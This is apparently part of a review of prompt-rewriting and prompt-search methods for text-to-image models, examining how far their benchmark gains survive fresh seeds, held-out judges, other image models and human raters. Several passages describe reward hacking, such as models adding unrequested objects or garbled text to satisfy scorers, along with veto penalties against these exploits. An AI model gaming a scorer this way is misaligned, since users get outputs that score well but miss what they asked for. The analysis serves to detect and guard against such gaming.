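When choosing among images generated from one prompt, the scorer affects which benchmark scores improve. Riise and colleagues picked the best of 195 images for each prompt from T2I-CompBench++. Choosing by CLIPScore raised the texture score from 0.61 to 0.70 but left the spatial score at 0.26. Choosing with LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge how well an image matches its prompt, raised the spatial score to 0.36. In a similar test with FLUX.1-dev, however, Ma and colleagues found that choosing by CLIPScore raised the spatial score from 0.24 to 0.30.

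Evidence from image-model training is mixed on whether detailed criteria help. In one example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), training on HPSv3, a single human-preference score, produced a high-scoring image that violated the prompt. Checking the image against separate written criteria revealed the missing details. But detailed questions can also cause problems. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev on about 18 yes/no questions per prompt, which covered only whether the requested content was there. A Gemini model preferred the resulting images to the original model's only 36.6% of the time.

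Adding a human-preference score raised the win rate to 58.9%, but the model still sometimes added objects that made the requested content easier to recognize. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The trained model also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table.

Prompt rewriters may have the same incentive. For one of their comparison methods, Kim and colleagues wrote a description of DSG for the rewriter. They wrote that extra detail is useful "only when it helps make those facts visually recognizable". This is good advice for raising the score, but the most recognizable version of an object may not be the one the user wanted.

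Ban and colleagues added questions about unwanted content, which raised the win rate from 58.9% to 60.5%. But when applied to every prompt, these questions also discouraged harmless background detail, and one background became flat white. Limiting the questions to prompts that called for strict adherence raised the win rate to 64.2%. This remedy depends on a language model correctly guessing whether the user wants strict adherence, and its guesses agreed with human labels on 89.5% of 400 prompts.

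#### Several scorers at once

Combining scorers helps most when they make different mistakes. In the teacup example, suppose that a second VQA model also passes 40% of wrong images, but its mistakes are independent of the first model's. Only 16% of wrong images would then pass both models, and the share of passing images that are correct would rise from 22% to 41%. If both models made the same mistakes, adding the second would not help.

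In the DrawBench test, Ma and colleagues ranked the images by each of three scores and chose the image with the best average rank. This gave the highest overall rating, 88.18. On T2I-CompBench, which tests only whether images match their prompts, the combination did worse than ImageReward alone in all six categories. Ma and colleagues blame the aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt. Combining scores therefore helps only if each one measures something relevant to the task.

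When Chen and colleagues trained a prompt rewriter without their image-quality criterion, image quality fell, which suggests that the alignment criteria alone did not maintain it. RATTPO raised scores on LLMGrader, which combines accuracy, creativity, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional effect. But a rise in the combined score could come from any of the five, including creativity at the expense of accuracy.

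In image-model training, Hong and colleagues found that combining a human-preference score with an object detector made the changes more moderate but didn't remove the distorted objects. Ba and colleagues found that averages can hide losses, so they measured the share of images that improved on every score. With their training method, 48% of images improved on both scores when they used two, but only 17% improved on all of them when they used four. A prompt search could likewise reject any rewrite that lowers one of the scores, although it would then reject most candidates.

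#### Pairwise judging

Maestro and the rewriter trained by Chen and colleagues both use pairwise judging. Tests of both showed that it can guide a rewriter well, but they didn't isolate its effect on overfitting. Comparing two images avoids the problem of a scale that keeps rising without limit, as in the toilet case, but it doesn't remove the judge's blind spots.

Ban and colleagues use comparisons for a narrower purpose when training an image model. Their model tended to make pictures look like photographs even when the prompt was for a cartoon. Whether an image is too photographic is hard to decide from that image alone, so a judge compares it with the original model's image for the same prompt, in both orders. A prompt search could likewise compare each image with one generated from the user's own wording.

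#### Stopping at a target score

Like OPT2I, every search method that Kim and colleagues tested stopped when it reached a perfect DSG score. Stopping early gives a search fewer chances to find a rewrite that exploits the scorer. But neither they nor Mañas and colleagues compared stopping with continuing the search, and the teacup example shows that a search can stop on a perfect score that is wrong.

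Decomposed CLIPScore has no perfect score, so a developer would have to choose a target. Using one target for all prompts is risky because the highest achievable score varies by prompt, as Ba and colleagues found when they generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts. If the target is higher than any good image can score, an image can reach it only through the scorer's errors. Ba and colleagues make this argument about training image models, and add that early stopping can prevent a collapse there without removing its cause. The argument also applies to a prompt search, which would need a separate target for each prompt.

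#### Penalties for known exploits

The simplest penalties for prompt rewriters apply to the text. Khanuja and colleagues, for example, used one to limit added words. Researchers have tested penalties for faults in the image itself mainly when training image models.

Hong and colleagues built a penalty for distorted objects, called ArtifactReward. A vision-language model answers whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and they improved the wording of that question with an automatic search that used about 200 example images. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher than the distorted one in 161 of 202 pairs. When they added it to training with the object detector, GPT-4o's ratings of the images rose from 0.41 to 0.56 for realism and from 0.29 to 0.32 for consistency.

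Ban and colleagues looked through 205 failures of their trained model and found two recurring exploits, unrequested garbled text and the drift toward photographs. They then tested two ways of using detectors for these faults. The first rewarded the model for avoiding them. The second was a veto that only cancels an undeserved reward:

new reward = *z* − *v* × max(*z*, 0)

Here *z* is the human-preference reward, measured relative to the average, and *v* is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. If a detector finds garbled text, a reward of 1.2 becomes 0, while a reward of −0.5 stays the same. Training with the veto gave a win rate of 63.5% against the original model, compared with 52.6% for the added reward. Ban and colleagues prefer the veto because the model gets no reward for avoiding a fault, so the detectors don't become another target to exploit.

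The version without detectors had about the same overall win rate, 64.2%. The detectors mainly changed which prompts the model did well on, with more wins for faithfulness and clean text and fewer for composition and style. Averaging the weights of the two versions raised the win rate to 66.0%. A prompt search could apply the veto more simply by discarding any rewrite whose images trigger a detector, but this would only catch exploits that someone has already noticed.

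## How much of the gain survives independent tests

A search could overstate its gain even if the scorer made no mistakes, because it keeps the rewrite with the highest measured score, and part of that score comes from luck with random seeds. The more rewrites the search tries, the more luck is likely to add to the highest score.

### The luckiest of 150 rewrites

Suppose a search tries 150 rewrites that are all equally good, with a true average score of 0.70. The scores of individual images vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the average of four images has a standard deviation of 0.2/√4, or 0.1. If these averages follow a bell curve and each rewrite's luck is independent of the others', the highest of the 150 will be about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean:

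0.70 + 2.65 × 0.1 ≈ 0.96

New images from the winning prompt would average 0.70, even though the search appears to have raised the score by 0.26. With 40 images per rewrite, the standard deviation of each rewrite's average score falls to about 0.03, and the winner appears to score about 0.78.

Making 40 images for every rewrite would take 6,000 images. Searching with four images per rewrite, then retesting only the best five rewrites on 40 new images each, would take fewer. The retest adds 200 images, and the best of the five would appear to score about 0.74.

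In practice, rewrites differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually real. The formula for scorer errors also applies here, with luck in place of error. If the rewrites' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, then with four images per rewrite, half of the winner's lead over the average rewrite is real. With 40 images, about 91% is. More images reduce the effect of luck but not a scorer's persistent errors.

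The calculation assumes that luck is independent across rewrites, but OPT2I uses the same four seeds for every rewrite where the image model allows it. Some seeds may give a good layout for almost any wording. This luck raises the scores of the user prompt and all the rewrites by about the same amount, so it doesn't affect which rewrite wins or its apparent gain. The remaining luck comes from how a particular wording combines with particular seeds. If each kind of luck accounts for half of the variance, the false gain in the example falls from 0.26 to 0.19. Similar rewrites also tend to give similar images, which reduces the false gain further.

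However, shared seeds make the remaining luck harder to detect. Rerunning the winning prompt with the same seeds reproduces the same four images and the same high score, so the result looks stable. The prompt has to be run with new seeds to check whether luck raised its score.

#### Signs of luck in OPT2I

Mañas and colleagues used 200 MSCOCO captions and fixed seeds to compare searches that made one, four or ten images per rewrite. The average rewrite improved by about the same amount in each search, but the best rewrite gained the most when each had only one image. The researchers attribute this to the greater variance of scores from single images. Lucky selection would produce the same pattern, because it raises the highest score without raising the average.

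When the seeds changed during the search, results improved more slowly and erratically with one image per rewrite. With four or ten images, the results were about the same as with fixed seeds. This supports using four images to guide the search, but the same four images shouldn't also be used to measure the final gain.

The main OPT2I results appear to reuse scores from the prompt search, since Mañas and colleagues report no retest on new seeds. Their comparison with Promptist gives OPT2I the same 11.21-point gain on LDM-2.1, which suggests that they reused the search scores there too. The largest gain, 24.93 points on PartiPrompts, came from CDM-M. This image model couldn't generate batches with fixed seeds, so its results are closer to the case where each prompt is scored on independent seeds, and luck has the most effect in that case.

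This luck doesn't hurt a user who wants a single picture, but OPT2I is meant to find a prompt that is better on average.

### What feedback adds to trying many wordings

Guided search and best-of-N paraphrasing both benefit from lucky selection, so comparing them at the same budget cancels much of the luck and shows more clearly how much the feedback contributes.

The table shows gains in DSG points on PartiPrompts. The 2024 figures come from Mañas and colleagues, and the 2026 figures from Kim and colleagues, who measured theirs on ten new seeds.

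| Search method and image model | Paraphrasing | Guided search | Share reached by paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT2I with Llama 2, LDM-2.1 (2024) | 19.2 | 22.2 | 86% |
| OPT2I with GPT-3.5, LDM-2.1 (2024) | 19.1 | 19.8 | 97% |
| OPT2I with Llama 2, CDM-M (2024) | 22.2 | 24.9 | 89% |
| OPT2I re-run, SDXL-Turbo (2026) | 14.2 | 16.8 | 85% |
| RATTPO, SDXL-Turbo (2026) | 14.2 | 17.5 | 81% |
| RATTPO, FLUX.1-schnell (2026) | 7.9 | 13.1 | 60% |

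In OPT2I's best setting, paraphrasing gained 22.24 points and the full method gained 24.93. A single round of feedback, with all 150 rewrites generated at once, gained 22.25. Feedback therefore added about 2.7 points over paraphrasing, and only when it was used over repeated rounds.

The advantage of feedback was similar in the 2026 re-run, where OPT2I beat paraphrasing by 2.6 points. The re-run used a different language model, image model and VQA model, and tested with fresh seeds. The close match may be partly a coincidence, since the re-run covered only 64 hard prompts. If the difference between the two methods had a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts, its average over 64 prompts would have a standard error of about 1.9 points (15/√64).

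Feedback helped more with FLUX.1-schnell, where RATTPO beat paraphrasing by 5.2 points. Changing the language model made less difference. With SDXL-Turbo, paraphrasing reached 82% of RATTPO's gain when both used Llama 4 Maverick and 85% when both used Mistral Small 4.

Some searches that used feedback did no better than paraphrasing. On fresh seeds, paraphrasing reached a DSG score of 0.617 and plain OPRO reached 0.619. EvoPrompt-DE, which combines parts of eight prompts into new ones and maintains a population of that size, reached 0.614. GEPA, which can use written feedback but received only scores here, reached 0.590.

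On fresh seeds, doubling the budget from 80 to 160 paraphrases did not help: the score went from 0.621 to 0.617. That drop is too small to mean anything, but on the search's own seeds the best score could not have fallen. The extra paraphrases added chances of a high score by luck without producing a better prompt. RATTPO's score rose from 0.639 to 0.650 with the same increase in budget.

Feedback matters more for scores that depend on taste. Paraphrasing reached 81% of RATTPO's gain on DSG, compared with 66% on ImageReward, 55% on LLMGrader and about half on ViPer. A faithful paraphrase may happen to describe a neglected object more clearly, but is unlikely to add the lighting a particular person prefers.

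Kim and colleagues tested only the prompts with the lowest starting scores, which may have inflated all the gains. Some of those prompts probably scored low because of unlucky seeds, and would have scored higher on new images without any rewriting. If the reported starting score came from the same images used to choose the prompts, each method's gain includes some of this improvement. The comparison between methods is unaffected, because they all share one starting score.

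OPT2I's 600-image comparison suggested that a user who wants one good picture can do better by trying more seeds than by trying more wordings. But the comparison used the same DSG scores to select and rank the images, so luck and scorer errors affected all the methods.

### A different model answers the questions

New seeds remove the effect of luck but not the scorer's errors, so Kim and colleagues rescored RATTPO's final images with a scorer that was not used in the search. They kept the DSG questions and the rules about which questions depend on others, but used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite instead of GPT-6 Luna to answer the questions.

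| Model answering the questions | User prompt | RATTPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, used in the search | 0.475 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, held out | 0.504 | 0.635 | 0.131 |

About three quarters of the gain carried over (0.131/0.175). Both models judged the same images, so luck with seeds can't explain the difference.

Overfitting to GPT-6 Luna could explain the missing quarter, but the choice of prompts could also account for part of it. Kim and colleagues presumably used GPT-6 Luna's answers to pick the low-scoring prompts, so prompts whose images it had wrongly failed were more likely to be in the test. This would make the starting score from GPT-6 Luna too low and the measured gain too large, even if the search had not exploited any of the model's errors. The other model did give a higher starting score.

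Because the questions stayed the same, the test couldn't reveal errors in them. For example, if a question mistakenly asked whether a hot dog is hot, a rewrite that added steam would probably lead both VQA models to answer yes. Neither score would reflect a detail that the questions left out.

Kim and colleagues report this test only for the user prompts and RATTPO, so it is unknown how much paraphrasing would gain in it. Paraphrasing gained 0.142 with GPT-6 Luna as the judge. If it gained as much in this test, it would be slightly ahead of RATTPO, which gained 0.131.

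When RATTPO rewrote prompts to raise their ImageReward score, which predicts human preference, the images' average score on HPSv2.1, another preference scorer, also rose from 0.260 to 0.279. The two scorers use different scales, so we can't say what share of the gain carried over.

Wan and colleagues also used a different judge to test Maestro, with Gemini 1.5 guiding the search and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a stronger model from the same family, evaluating the results. They repeated the evaluation with other models to check that the results did not depend on the choice of judge.

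Maestro had the best average DSG scores in that evaluation, but Promptist did surprisingly well for a rewriter based on GPT-2. It scored 0.873 on the hard PartiPrompts and 0.849 on DSG-1k, beating the plain rewrite on both sets and OPT2I on DSG-1k. When Wan and colleagues ranked the six methods on each DSG-1k prompt, Promptist's average rank was 2.87 and Maestro's was 2.83.

The Maestro result differs sharply from the 2024 test on MSCOCO, where Promptist lowered the DSG score. The Maestro test allowed up to eight images per prompt and used only prompts whose original wording had repeatedly failed. Both conditions favor a rewriter whose results vary widely.

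### Other benchmarks and image models

Lucky selection is less of a concern for a trained rewriter that produces only one prompt per request, because it doesn't choose among scored attempts. The usual test, GenEval, also scores images with an object detector that wasn't used to train RePrompt or Chen and colleagues' rewriter. The main uncertainty is whether the gains extend to other kinds of prompts and other image models.

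#### From GenEval to T2I-CompBench

RePrompt's training prompts followed GenEval's templates, so T2I-CompBench is a more independent test. Wu and colleagues trained the rewriter with FLUX.1-dev and also tried it with two other image models, Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and PixArt-Σ. The table shows the change in score when the rewritten prompts replace the user prompts. The T2I-CompBench figures are averages over the six categories they report, and the untrained rewriter is the language model that RePrompt started from.

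| Image model | GenEval, untrained | GenEval, RePrompt | T2I-CompBench, untrained | T2I-CompBench, RePrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | +0.02 | +0.10 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| SD3 | −0.01 | +0.06 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| PixArt-Σ | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.04 |

RePrompt's gains were smaller on T2I-CompBench than on GenEval with all three image models. With FLUX.1-dev, the position score on GenEval rose by 0.44, but the spatial score on T2I-CompBench rose only from 0.25 to 0.33. The two benchmarks score images differently, so these gains can't be compared exactly. Still, much of RePrompt's improvement on GenEval seems to depend on that benchmark's type of prompt.

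The spatial improvement carried over to other image models. On GenEval, RePrompt raised the position score from 0.22 to 0.59 with SD3 and from 0.10 to 0.40 with PixArt-Σ. The counting score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 with PixArt-Σ but fell from 0.62 to 0.60 with SD3.

On T2I-CompBench, RePrompt slightly lowered SD3's scores for color (from 0.794 to 0.787) and texture (from 0.722 to 0.718). The untrained rewriter lowered them much more, to 0.723 and 0.658. RePrompt's ability to rewrite a prompt without making the image much worse therefore transferred to a new benchmark and a new image model.

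#### From one image model to another

Chen and colleagues examined transfer between image models more thoroughly. They trained four rewriters, each with a different image model, and tested each one on both FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The table gives the GenEval scores.

| Source of the prompt | FLUX.1-schnell | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| User | 0.67 | 0.70 |
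| Rewriter trained with FLUX.1-schnell | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Rewriter trained with FLUX.1-dev | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Rewriter trained with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Rewriter trained with JanusPro | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Neither image model did best with the rewriter trained for it. The rewriters seem to have learned ways of describing a scene that work for several image models. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because developers train those models on similar captions. The result is good evidence against overfitting to one image model, but weaker evidence against overfitting to the judge, because all four rewriters were trained with the same judge.

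Transfer also has limits, as PromptEnhancer-32B's results with GPT-Image-2.5 showed. With JanusPro, the effect of Chen and colleagues' rewriter depended on the benchmark. The GenEval score dropped, mostly because counting fell from 0.59 to 0.38 and attribute binding from 0.65 to 0.43. But the TIFA score rose from 0.846 to 0.885, and the T2I-CompBench++ color score rose from 0.529 to 0.786. The T2I-CompBench++ result is less independent than TIFA's because some training prompts came from the same collection.

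#### From one judge to another

Chen and colleagues tested their rewriter with GPT-4o, a different judge from the one they used in training. Besides the comparisons with DALL-E 3, they had GPT-4o directly compare images generated from original and rewritten PartiPrompts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the image from the rewritten prompt, with 0.5 meaning no overall preference.

| Image model | Quality | Aesthetics | Alignment |
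|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.524 | 0.583 | 0.592 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.510 | 0.584 | 0.625 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.599 | 0.743 | 0.542 |
| JanusPro | 0.616 | 0.674 | 0.687 |

The PartiPrompts test used prompts and a judge that were not used to train the rewriter. Alignment improved with every image model, which is some of the best evidence that a trained rewriter learns more than the biases of the judge used in training. But both judges are multimodal models, so they may share biases, such as scoring detailed scenes higher.

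A win rate also doesn't measure the size of an improvement, and many small improvements can produce a clear preference. With rewritten prompts, FLUX.1-dev won 62.5% of the alignment comparisons, while its TIFA score rose 2.4 points, from 85.7% to 88.1%.

The test set introduced in *PromptEnhancer* is less independent of the training reward. Its 3,000 English and 3,687 Chinese prompts are labeled with many of the same points that the judge scored during training, so a good result wouldn't rule out problems that those points miss. The English prompts are typically around 500 characters long, and the Chinese ones about 100. Short requests, for which rewriting should matter most, are rare in the English set.

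### Comparisons by people

Mañas and colleagues call human judgment the most reliable way to evaluate consistency, but they did not have people compare images from the original and rewritten prompts when they tested OPT2I. Neither did Kim and colleagues for RATTPO, Wu and colleagues for RePrompt, or Chen and colleagues for their rewriter.

Wan et al. ran a small blind study of Maestro with three of their colleagues as raters. For each comparison, the raters saw the user prompt and two images in random order, but not the rewritten prompts. They clicked the image they preferred "given the user prompt" and could stop whenever they liked. Overall, they preferred Maestro's images.

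Raters compared each Maestro image with one from LM-BBO, the strongest competing method in the automatic comparisons. The study therefore supports Maestro's way of revising prompts over LM-BBO's, but it doesn't establish how much either improves on the user's original wording, because the pairs included no images made from that wording. Raters could also prefer an image because it was prettier. A rater who saw a prompt written by someone else could only guess what that person had left unsaid.

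The human raters could not call a tie, but when Wan and colleagues split the automatic judge's ties equally between the two methods, its preferences closely matched the raters'. This gives some support to the paper's automatic comparisons with other methods, though the raters were three colleagues, too few to represent ordinary users.

The supplement to *PromptEnhancer* shows side-by-side images generated from original and rewritten prompts. Selected examples can illustrate a method's effects but not measure how often it helps.

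The human evidence is stronger for rewriting in general. In Kamath and colleagues' study, people checked the images, and a plain rewrite roughly doubled the share of harder prompts that FLUX.1-dev got entirely right. That rewrite was not optimized for a consistency score. The human evidence therefore supports the claim that rewriting can make images more faithful, but the evidence that optimizing for a score helps further comes mostly from automatic tests.

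### A test that separates the explanations

A better test would combine precautions that existing studies have mostly used one at a time. For a search that tries 150 rewrites with four images each, it could work as follows:

1. **Requests.** People write requests for pictures they actually want, and the test uses a random sample of them. If the researchers also want results for difficult requests, they choose those with one set of images and measure the starting scores on another.
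2. **Equal budgets.** The guided search and best-of-N paraphrasing each get 600 images. A third method makes 600 images from the user's unchanged prompt and keeps the best, for comparison with the best single image from each of the others. A plain rewrite, with no search, shows what the cheapest option achieves.
3. **Fresh seeds.** The researchers fix each method's final prompt, then make 40 new images from it and from the user prompt, with the same new seeds for all of them. None of these images influences the choice of prompt.
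4. **An independent scorer.** A language model that took no part in the search writes new questions from the user prompt, and a new VQA model answers them. Some questions check for likely additions, such as extra objects or an unrequested style. People check a sample of both the questions and the answers.
5. **A drift check.** Reviewers compare each final prompt with the request and record contradictions, omissions and additions separately. The researchers also measure whether the images for each request have become more alike.
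6. **Human judgment.** The people who wrote the requests compare images from the original and final prompts in random order, without seeing the rewritten text. They say which image better matches what they asked for and, separately, which one they would rather keep. They can also answer that there is no difference.

The smaller the expected preference, the more comparisons a study needs. If people truly prefer the rewritten version 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the study needs nearly 800. Several ratings of the same request provide less information than the same number spread over different requests, because they share a prompt and often the same images.
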